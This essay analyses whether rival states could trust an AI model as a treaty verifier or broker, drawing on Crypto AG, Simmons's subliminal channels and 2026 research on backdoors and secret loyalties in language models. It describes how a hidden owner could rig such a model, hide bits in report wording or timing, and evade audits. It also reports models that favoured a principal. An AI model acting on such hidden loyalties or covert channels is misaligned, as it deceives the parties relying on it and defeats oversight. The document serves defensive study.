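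Switzerland has slightly loosened one legal barrier to sharing data with foreign authorities. A Swiss company that gives customer data directly to foreign prosecutors without a permit or another legal basis may be committing a crime. Since late October 2026, companies such as Proton and Swisscom have been able to apply for a special permit to hand data to law enforcement in the European Union (Steiger, *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben*, 2026). The government describes this as a transitional rule to keep companies from facing conflicting obligations under Swiss and EU law (Netzwoche, *Schweizer Tech-Dienste dürfen Daten mit europäischen Strafverfolgern teilen*, 2026).

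The dispute threatens these firms' business because they sell their services partly on the strength of Swiss law, which the government can change. Their customers are still much better off than Crypto AG's were, because they can read the new rules, hear the companies object and move their data if they dislike the result. But none of this would reveal a secret arrangement of the kind that the Delegation considers lawful, so a customer who left Proton over the surveillance ordinance would be reacting only to the access that Switzerland announces.

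## Where the comparison with an AI verifier or broker holds and where it fails

Proton's customers trust the company with their own e-mail. Rival states that shared an AI system would have to trust its supplier with more, because the system would have access to both sides' secrets and give each side information about the other.

An AI verifier would examine evidence, often secret, and report whether a party is keeping an agreement. Suppose two states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each could prove it had complied by showing the other its computer logs, but the logs would also reveal its methods. The states could instead give their logs to a model that reports only whether each has kept to the limit.

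An AI broker would receive private information from rival parties and propose terms or carry them out. Each state could tell the broker the most it would concede, which no negotiator would tell the other side, and the broker would look for a deal both could accept.

### Models as trusted third parties

Human auditors and mediators already do this kind of work, but they remember what they have seen. For some questions, a cryptographic protocol can replace them. One from 1982 lets two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. But such protocols only work for questions that can be written as an exact calculation, and nobody knows how to do that for "is this laboratory developing a weapon?"

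*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed using an AI model for such questions. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two numbers and the only possible outputs "first" and "second". The model must be trustworthy and capable of the task, and it must keep no memory of what it has read. The parties must be able to check that the agreed model and prompt are in use and that information leaves only by the agreed route.

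One of their examples is a small AI verifier. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model gets access to the company's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO". In another example, closer to a broker, several research groups submit lists of their current projects, and models acting for them determine whether any of the groups are competing. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier suggested asking a model which of two secret business plans is the riskier investment. In March 2025 he still called the idea "mostly science fiction".

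Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic proofs. They tested whether Gemini-1.5-Flash could check solutions to a simple puzzle, colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. It was right 35 percent of the time and recognised only 14 percent of the correct solutions. A verifier with that record would accuse most honest parties of cheating. Models have become far more capable since then, so lack of ability is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

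Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could host the model, and they assume that somebody has already checked it for known backdoors. Crypto AG's customers made much the same assumption about their Swiss supplier. The proposal requires a weaker kind of trust than a human mediator would, because the parties rely on the system's design and limits rather than on someone's discretion, but this helps only if they can check the design.

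*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a newer way to provide part of that check. The model runs inside secure hardware that produces tamper-resistant evidence of the computation for several parties. This evidence can show that the agreed model produced a verdict, but not that the model doesn't secretly favor one side. Even if Crypto AG had proved that an H-460 was running its official algorithm, the NSA could still have read the messages.

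### Where a hidden owner could act

| Place | What a hidden owner could do | Nearest equivalent at Crypto AG |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples that teach the model to treat one side's evidence leniently | NSA and ZfCh designs that reached the engineers as outside advice |
| Weights, the numbers a model has learned | Alter them after training, or give some customers a different file | Secure and readable versions of the HC-740 |
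| Chips | Copy data out or change a calculation | The memory chips that held the HC-520's algorithm |
| Hosting | Read and record the inputs, or switch the system off | None, because customers ran their own machines |
| Updates | Replace an honest model with a rigged one | Repairs that installed a new readable algorithm |
| Evidence | Feed false data to an honest model | None |

A hidden owner could also influence the prompt, much as the NSA and the CIA rewrote Crypto AG's manuals. A sound model would clear too many violators if it were asked only about "confirmed" violations and the evidence usually fell slightly short of confirmation.

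A state that wants to cheat can doctor its own logs, so false evidence is a danger even without a hidden owner. But someone who secretly controlled the sensors or the data link could get false verdicts from a model nobody had tampered with.

A neutral supplier would probably control only some of these places. TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that the products American technology companies sell to governments that want more control over their AI often change the form of a country's dependence on those companies without removing it. In France, for example, the defence group Thales owns most of the cloud provider S3NS, which runs on Google's technology. OpenAI's products for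 governments do not let a country inspect or modify the underlying systems.

A Swiss firm that hosted an AI verifier in Geneva might be running a foreign model on foreign chips. Customers could infer even less from its address than from Crypto AG's, because Crypto AG at least built its machines in Switzerland.

### Leaks, false verdicts and tilted terms

As far as the published record shows, Crypto AG's owners used its rigged cipher machines only to read customers' messages, not to change them. A rigged AI verifier could leak the secrets it examines, return false verdicts, or do both. A false finding of compliance would let the verifier's owner break the agreement, and a false finding that the other side had broken it could give the owner an excuse to abandon it.

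False verdicts are riskier for a hidden owner than leaks, because other people may be able to check them. A state that has kept its promises knows at once that an accusation is wrong, but not whether it was a mistake or deliberate. A false clearance is safer for the owner because the party it favours will not complain, but the other side may still learn of the violation, for example from its own spies.

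When a verifier is found to have missed a violation, how strongly a state should suspect rigging depends on how often honest verifiers miss violations. Suppose an honest verifier catches 90 percent of violations, while a rigged one overlooks all of its hidden owner's violations. The rigged verifier is then ten times as likely to miss a given violation by the owner. A state that had put the chance of rigging at 10 percent should raise it to about 53 percent after discovering one such miss. If honest verifiers caught only half of all violations, the state should raise it to only about 18 percent. Frequent honest errors therefore help a hidden owner avoid suspicion, just as the H-460's accidental faults probably helped to hide its deliberate weakness.

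A rigged broker could favor its owner without saying anything false. Suppose one state will accept at most 60 inspections a year and the other insists on at least 40, so both would agree to any number in between. An even-handed broker might propose 50, while one that secretly served the first state might propose 42. The second state would accept, because 42 is better than no agreement, and it could not tell how lopsided the deal was without knowing the first state's limit. The two states could compare their limits afterwards, but then each would enter the next negotiation knowing roughly how far the other would go.

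At Camp David in 1978, the American mediators could at best have inferred Egypt's limits from intercepted telegrams. The parties would tell an AI broker their limits directly, so a hidden owner could learn them without intercepting or decrypting anything.

### Changing a model and looking inside it

Crypto AG needed an engineer with a soldering iron to change the algorithm in an HC-520, but a company that hosts an AI model can replace it remotely. A hosted model can also become unavailable within about a minute, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded. On 12 June 2026 his computer was sending "hi" to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 about once a minute. It got a reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message a minute later.

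Willison could see that the model had gone, but if a host replaced a verifier with a slightly different one, customers might see no error message or other sign of the change. The host could also put the honest version back before an inspection. By contrast, Crypto AG's machines stayed in its customers' offices for years, and the Swiss army could still examine one from a neighbouring country in 1982.

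A model is also harder to inspect than a circuit. An engineer with patience could open an H-460, trace the wires and write down the algorithm. A large model consists of billions of numbers set by an automated training process, and even its developers cannot say what most of them do. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current methods for studying the inner workings of advanced models are inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to another party.

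A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance one actor's interests without disclosure. Researchers have begun training such models to see whether auditors can detect them. But a model could also favour one side because its training data happened to contain more documents from that side. A biased model would therefore have a possible innocent explanation, which would make intent very difficult to prove.

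### Why rival states would be harder to fool

Crypto AG's customers were not negotiating with the people who read their messages. Iran bought a machine from a Swiss salesman, and the CIA's role was hidden. States that agreed on a shared verifier would know from the start that the other side had a motive to tamper with it. They would send specialists to look for tampering, and could make access to the system a condition of signing.

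They would also examine the same system, whereas Crypto AG's customers tested their own machines and complained separately. If two rivals tested one verifier and discussed the results, both would learn of any weakness that either reported. A state might still keep a flaw secret to exploit it, as the Argentine navy hoped to do in 1979.

A negotiating state could turn down a verifier without proving intent. The Swiss police needed firm grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but a state can refuse a verifier because it dislikes one test result. However, there may be no agreement without a verifier, and a government that badly wants the agreement may accept a repair as readily as Crypto AG's customers did.

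Access to the model before signing is valuable but limited. Schneier points out that both sides could test the model in their own laboratories as often as they liked. Crypto AG's customers could test their machines too, and even those who found flaws are not known to have discovered who owned the company. Even repeated tests of a model may not include the case its hidden owner cares about.

Full access also helps a party that wants to cheat. As Shumailov and colleagues note, anyone with a copy of an open model can privately search for inputs that fool it. A state could test thousands of versions of a doctored log on its own copy until one passed, then submit that one. The parties would have to weigh this risk against the risk of relying on a model they could not examine.

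A simpler way to protect against leaks is to limit the output. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into hardware, which the parties X-ray to compare it with its blueprints. A metal enclosure blocks radio signals, and the model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10. Each answer carries just over three bits, far too few to leak a weapon design. But limiting the output does not prevent false verdicts, because a single bit is enough to call a violator compliant.

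### Simmons and the missile silos

Suspicious experts can still miss a leak, as nearly happened to the United States in the 1970s. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons.

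ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story in more detail. The United States would have moved 100 missiles around among the silos, with decoy transports to confuse observers. A sealed unit in each silo would have detected whether a missile was there and reported "missile" or "no missile". The Soviets would have built the part of the unit that authenticated the report, so that they could trust it. If they had queried all 1,000 silos and got more than 100 "missile" replies, they would have known the Americans had broken the agreement.

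The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia. Simmons noticed that the Soviet-built part could hide extra information in the code that authenticated each reply. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Ten hidden bits in a reply could therefore have revealed to the Soviets where a missile was, which the plan was meant to conceal. The NSA accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

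(The account rests largely on Simmons's own recollection, and a reader of the blog doubted that he had remembered the treaty and the type of missile correctly. The United States dropped the moving-missile scheme because of its cost, not because of the flaw.)

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how such a leak could get past a careful inspector. It considers a sensor that sends messages out of a host country. The host must be able to read every message, to check that it contains only what the parties agreed, but must not be able to forge one. In the paper's example, a valid message consists of 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros, and the sensor encrypts all 64 bits together. The host has a key that decrypts messages but cannot encrypt them. A ciphertext that the host makes up at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends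 in 16 zeros.

Now suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and both produce ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the expected message and lets it through. The receiver checks which key the sensor used and reads one as a 0 and the other as a 1. The decrypted message contains nothing extra, because the hidden bit is in the choice between two equally valid ciphertexts. Simmons called this kind of covert channel a subliminal channel.

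The hidden bit doubles the number of valid ciphertexts in this design, so a forger's chance of success also doubles, to 1 in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would raise it to 1 in 64, and somebody might notice. But Simmons found that newer digital signatures could carry hidden information without making forgery easier.

A toy version of one scheme, by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, shows where the hidden message goes. The sums wrap round at 22, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The sender has a permanent secret number, here 7, and is supposed to pick a new random number for each signature, here 3. From the 3, the sender calculates a public number, 10. (In this example, 5 × 5 × 5 is 125, which leaves 10 after division by 23.) To sign the message 17, the sender then looks for the number y that solves:

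17 = 7 × 10 + 3 × y

The answer is 19, because 70 + 57 is 127, which is five times 22 plus 17. The sender publishes 17, 10 and 19, and anyone with the public key can confirm the signature is genuine.

But a dishonest sender can use the 3 as a hidden message instead of picking it at random. A partner who knows the secret 7 can subtract 70 from 17, divide by 19 under the same wrap-round rules, and recover the 3. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody else can work out the hidden number or tell that it was not random. Simmons calculated that such signatures could carry as much hidden information as open information.

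He presented the problem publicly in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape while a warden reads their letters. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the puzzle was a ruse to interest academics in the problem while the treaty work was still classified.

### Hidden bits in an AI report

An AI verifier that writes its reports in ordinary language has the same kind of free choice. If a report has eight places where either of two expressions would do, such as "the inspectors" or "the inspection team", there are 2⁸, or 256, equally acceptable wordings. The choice among them can carry 8 bits, or one byte, so a thousand such reports can carry 1,000 bytes.

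That is less than a page of text, but it could do serious damage. Identifying which 100 of 1,000 silos hold missiles takes 1,000 bits, at ten bits per missile, and these would fit into the wording of 125 reports. If the model scrambled the hidden bits with a secret key, its choice of words would look like ordinary variation. Every report would also be true, so checking the facts would not reveal the leak.

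The hidden owner of a verifier might not have to intercept its reports. Crypto AG's owners needed listening stations to collect their customers' traffic, but a verifier normally sends its reports to all the parties. If one of those parties secretly owned the verifier, it would receive the same reports as everyone else, but only it could read the leaked information hidden in them.

A verifier that can answer only yes or no may still be able to pass on other information by choosing when to answer. If it can delay its answer by any whole number of seconds from 0 to 15 without attracting attention, the delay has 16 possible values and can carry four bits, compared with at most one for the verdict. Shumailov and colleagues expect their system to be vulnerable to such side channels, which also include power use and electromagnetic signals.

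The leak in Simmons's signatures turned out to be largely preventable. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed an "active warden", possibly the host country, that mixes its own random numbers into the exchange. This destroys any information the sender has hidden there but leaves the authentication valid. The sender can still signal one bit by making the warden stop the exchange, but the warden sees this happen. A host could treat an AI report similarly, by rewriting it in a fixed form and releasing it at a fixed time, but the parties would then have to trust whoever rewrote it.

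### An honest supplier under orders

A government can also order a supplier to stop serving its customers, so a supplier can fail them even if it has no hidden owner or backdoor. This happened in June 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison lost access less than five hours after the order arrived.

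Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. The government's reasons are known mainly from press reports. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models.

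Access returned in stages. In a letter dated 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

An order like this would affect a state that relied on an AI verifier very differently from secret control. The models stopped working, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the order changed their answers. A state that gets no verdict knows it, and can suspend its own obligations or send human inspectors. Crypto AG's customers had no such warning, because their machines kept working.

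An open order could still do a lot of harm. A government that wanted to break an agreement could switch off the verifier first, or restore it for friends before rivals. Neutral countries can interrupt supplies too, as Switzerland did when it suspended the export licences of Crypto AG's successor firms.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government published neither the June order nor its legal basis, which was probably the export control law of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department impose licence requirements on a company by private letter, and the department has regularly done so with semiconductor makers. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it, and because the models' disappearance could not have been hidden. A secret order to record what certain customers typed would have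 been much easier to hide, and an honest company under such an order could end up doing what a secretly owned one does.

Moving the computers abroad does not necessarily put them beyond the reach of American law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that American law still applies to the companies there. Some governments buy systems with no connection to the supplier's network, partly to protect against a remote "kill switch".

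Rival states could each keep a complete copy of the verifier on their own computers. The supplier then couldn't switch it off, even under orders, or change it with a secret update. But if the supplier had built a secret loyalty into the model before handing it over, every copy would have that loyalty.

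## Whether a secret loyalty in an AI model can be found

A state with its own copy of an AI verifier could test it for months and still miss a secret loyalty, because a model with such a loyalty can behave well on nearly every question its testers think to ask.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is deliberate and undisclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the actor that a secret loyalty serves the "principal". In a rigged verifier, the principal would be the hidden owner or a government that the owner wanted to help.

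Suppose a verifier clears country A of a violation that it would have reported in country B. A secret loyalty to A would explain this, but so would several other things.

If the model had an ordinary backdoor, it would clear A only when a particular signal, such as a certain file name, appeared in the evidence. Whoever planted the backdoor would have chosen both the signal and the response in advance. Someone who plants a secret loyalty chooses whom the model should help, and may let the model decide when and how. The two overlap, since a backdoor that always helps A is also a very narrow secret loyalty.

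The verifier's published rules might also favor A in unclear cases. This would be an open bias, and B could object to it before signing. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties.

A model might also favour one side by accident. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model that advised a company while reporting to its chief executive. The model had information showing that the executive's bonus depended on an operating-income target, which the company could reach more easily by cutting investment in a way that would harm shareholders. The model's advice leaned towards the executive's interests, although nobody had asked for this and it had been instructed to be objective.

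In July 2025 Grok 4, a publicly available model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about who made it. On that account, Grok's deference to Musk was not a secret loyalty. But outsiders could not have confirmed the explanation from the answers alone, because a planted loyalty to Musk could have produced the same answers.

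### How broad a loyalty can be

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how widely the loyalty is active, from a narrow trigger to a constant watch for opportunities. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed response to whatever it judges would help its principal. A verifier that was secretly loyal to country A might behave in any of these ways:

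| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Reports "compliant" whenever a log contains a certain code | On seeing the code, works out how best to help A in that case |
| **Always active** | Resolves every doubtful measurement in A's favour | Weighs each case and helps A when this seems useful and safe |

Researchers have mostly built and studied narrow loyalties. Nobody has settled whether current methods can produce a model with a reliable loyalty of the broadest kind, which would be the most dangerous in a verifier. No single input would reveal such a loyalty, and the model might behave perfectly whenever a check seemed likely. But it would have to track its principal's interests across many cases, which might leave traces inside it.

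### Questioning a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave a narrow loyalty to three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three sizes had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models were loyal to a politician whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence, in about 70 percent of conversations. They did so in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the extreme intent, and in at most 1 percent of conversations where a different politician would have benefited.

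The researchers then audited the models with black-box access, so they could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques, including asking a model outright whom it served and writing the start of its answer for it. They repeated the audit with different amounts of prior knowledge, collecting 150 answers from each model each time. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty. The last column is for ordinary versions of the same models, which had no secret loyalty.

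| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, and when this loyalty is active | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, and who benefits, but not when | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Both who benefits and when | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

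Knowing when the loyalty was active did not help an auditor who lacked the politician's name. Once the auditor had the name, 10 to 17 percent of answers to direct questions revealed the loyalty.

These rates are per answer, so asking repeatedly might help. If one answer in 20 reveals the loyalty and the answers are independent, an auditor who asks 60 times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

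Recognising that answer is the harder part, because models under this kind of questioning often describe loyalties they do not have. Lamerton and Roger first had another AI model pick out the revealing answers. They told it exactly which loyalty to look for, but when they read the 106 answers it flagged, only 71 were correct. An auditor facing an unknown model would have no description of the real loyalty to compare its answers with.

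The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores for loyal and ordinary models were largely indistinguishable until they specified both the politician and the circumstances. With those details, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the loyal models. But it also got loyal-looking answers from ordinary models, including in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest one. An auditor who had only that model to test could easily have accused an honest supplier.

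Comparing different possible principals worked better. When the researchers asked the middle-sized model the full set of questions with different politicians' names, it gave revealing answers 18 percent of the time for its real principal and 4 to 8 percent of the time for four other politicians.

A state that audits a shared verifier already has a main suspect, the rival it is signing the agreement with. This gives it an advantage over an auditor who knows only that secret loyalties exist. But the verifier could be secretly loyal to a third party. India might have checked a Crypto AG machine for signs of Pakistani influence, when the company's owners were American and German.

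Access to the training data helped more than questioning. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations by how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight came from the planted material, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When it was one in 32, one of the three with the worst rating was planted. These numbers are tiny, but a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker may be able to make harmful training data look innocent. A supplier with a hidden owner could also leave the worst files out of what it hands over.

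### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a verifier misbehaves on one input in 10,000, and a state tests it on 1,000 inputs chosen at random. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of missing the trigger, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The state would therefore miss the trigger about 90 percent of the time. It would need around 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. If the model acted on the trigger only 70 percent of the time, as the loyal Qwen models did, the state would need about 43,000 tests.

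A hidden owner could also choose a signal that almost never occurs by chance. If the signal is one particular ten-digit number, a random ten-digit number has about a one in ten billion chance of matching it, so no realistic amount of random testing would find it.

Testers do much better if they can guess where to look. Suppose all the triggering inputs concern one type of military site, and 1 percent of all inputs concern that type. Within that group, the trigger appears in one input out of 100, and a set of 1,000 tests drawn from the group would miss it only about once in 23,000 attempts. The testers would still have to notice that the verdict was wrong, so they would need cases whose right answers they already knew.

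### Looking inside the model

A state with the model's weights can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft to do this. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, picks out recurring phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and its answers in a suspicious way. This requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

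The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with one fixed sentence, and five of six that responded by writing insecure computer code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But the five fixed-sentence models it missed had scores close to zero, so a user could not have told from the result that the scan had failed.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and should not be treated as a "silver bullet". The scanner also needs the model files, so a customer who can reach a verifier only over the internet cannot scan it. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mostly studied fixed triggers and did not cover backdoors that respond to context, as a secret loyalty in a verifier probably would.

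A clean scan is less reassuring if the hidden owner chose a kind of loyalty that the scanner rarely catches. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is rigged. If the scanner catches 88 percent of rigged models and never flags a clean one, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 percent. If it catches only 10 percent of models with the kind of loyalty the owner chose, the chance is still about 9 percent.

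In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model, which they assumed to be clean, to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learned the suspect model's everyday behaviour but not what it did in rare cases missing from those prompts. The researchers then ran both models on new prompts and looked for those on which the two differed most.

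One backdoored model in the study produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation, but they still stood out in the comparison, so an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would have had a good clue to its subject. The method gave clear signals for all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers had put a few prompts close to the triggers into the test set, and all the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

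The method misses hidden behaviour that is always active, because the imitation learns it too and the difference disappears. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a verifier, since one that leaned slightly towards country A in every case would pass. Haselhorst and colleagues also say that their comparison of models before and after training cannot show whether anyone installed a behaviour deliberately. In one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of the memorised examples that the Microsoft scanner relies on, though their method could strengthen that evidence.

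Other results from inside the model are strong in the laboratory but may not hold outside it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and could tell almost perfectly when a known backdoor was about to act. It cautions that the same signs might not appear in a different family of models, or with a backdoor trained against the detector. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful behaviour and tried to work out the trigger, which was based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

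Lamerton and Roger did not look inside their models, but the GitHub user 2vane has since tried this on a model from the same family. *LoyalLens* (2026) compared models loyal to fictional principals with honest models trained on almost identical data. The prototype told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that had nothing to do with the principal. However, it needed the honest model for comparison, and a detector for one principal did not work for another. A state that received a verifier from a supplier would have no honest version to compare it with.

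Even the best tools may face a theoretical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories (abstract in Schneier's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models*, 2022). The first is that whoever trains a classifier, of any kind, can plant a backdoor in it so that an observer who can only query the original and altered versions cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. This proof relies on digital signatures that nobody can forge. The second applies only to two kinds of model, Random Fourier Features and random ReLU networks. For these, even an observer who has the complete network and its training data has no efficient test for whether the model is clean. Both results assume that the observer has limited computing power, and neither proves that a backdoor in a modern language model can be hidden from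 someone who has its weights.

### Why the threat may be manageable

Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties serious but addressable. A misaligned model, meaning one that picks up unintended goals in training, could end up pursuing almost anything, but a secretly loyal model serves a specific principal, so defenders have a better idea of what to test for. Dave Banerjee goes further in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), arguing that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment.

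Part of the argument that a secret loyalty can be found is that few people could plausibly be the principal. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors could test for each of them by name. Lamerton and Roger agree that this is possible but warn that it could take many audits, because auditors would have to test for each principal in each set of circumstances that might activate the loyalty. With 25 principals, 40 possible circumstances and 20 audits of each combination, an auditor would need 20,000 audits, which a government could probably afford. With 2,000 principals, the auditor would need 1.6 million.

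Defenders can also practise by building loyal models of their own, learning what traces the loyalty leaves, and looking for those traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since such traces may not exist. More models to practise on are becoming available. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models and sets a task much like the one a treaty partner would face. The tester has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted model for comparison, and cannot be sure that anything is wrong.

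Customers could also compare models from different companies. One principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them, so if three models examine the same evidence and only one keeps favouring country A, there is reason to suspect that model. Banerjee concedes that this fails if a single actor compromises every leading company, or if one company's model gets so far ahead that no other model can check its work. The cipher trade is a discouraging precedent, because Western intelligence services had influence over most of the makers on the Crypto Museum's list.

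Banerjee's other reasons depend on an honest developer. An attacker would probably have an AI system do the technical work and would have to instruct it in plain language, which the company could find in its logs. The company could then dismiss the culprit and train a clean model. But a hidden owner that controlled the company could also control the logs and decide who was dismissed. Crypto AG, for example, dismissed Peter Frutiger, who had given Syria a secure algorithm.

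A government that planted a loyalty in someone else's model would also be harder to punish than an employee. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, and diplomatic damage and potential sanctions for a state. Hardly any foreign state reacted to the Crypto AG disclosures, according to the Swiss government.

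## Safeguards that do not depend on the supplier being neutral

If tests can miss a secret loyalty and few governments would punish a state for planting one, the parties to an agreement need safeguards that work even when their supplier has a hidden owner. Some would make that owner easier to find, and others would limit what any owner could do.

### Naming the true owners

The parties could refuse to deal with a supplier unless it names whoever ultimately controls it. If enough of Crypto AG's customers had insisted on this, the CIA and the BND could have named Siemens, which had agreed to pose as the owner, and most customers would probably have believed it. The rule would also have failed to reveal American influence in the 1960s, when Hagelin did own Crypto AG but took American money to decide who could buy which machines.

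For an AI verifier, the declaration would therefore have to cover contracts and government payments as well as shares, and include the companies that supply the chips and hosting. Even if an intelligence service lied about ownership, the other parties might be able to prove it without finding a backdoor. The Swiss police found a Liechtenstein foundation with unidentified German backers, which was too little for a criminal case but would have been enough to drop the supplier under an agreement that made unexplained ownership a sufficient reason.

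### Opening up the design

Crypto AG's customers had the weak algorithms in their own machines, but each had to extract and test them alone. If the company had published the algorithms, outside mathematicians could have tested them too, and every customer would have heard about a flaw at the same time. The outsiders would probably have found flaws, since Jürg Spörndli and Mengia Caflisch broke algorithms in the HC-500 series without knowing that anyone had weakened them on purpose.

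*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, recommends that states develop verification equipment openly or together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons. It also suggests paying large bounties to anyone who finds a serious flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the chip designer Nvidia had no bounty programme, and that companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw. A working backdoor into treaty verification equipment would be worth far more to an intelligence service.

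An open design also helps cheats, so Harack and colleagues would open the equipment to both sides but keep some of the tests secret. Harack (2026) adds another reason for secrecy in *AI Verification*, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. But a state could hide something in a secret test, such as code that copies the other side's data. The Oxford report proposes "meta-evaluations" to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but says they may never be perfect.

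Openness helps less with the model itself, since its weights do not reveal how it will behave.

### Two trials of jointly approved code

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested a way for two organisations to approve a computation without showing each other their secrets. Its partners were the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Anthropic played the owner of a secret model and the institute the owner of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

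1. Each side provided an invented stand-in with the same format as its secret file.
2. A researcher used the stand-ins to write the test program.
3. Both sides read the program and the rules for using it, then signed them.
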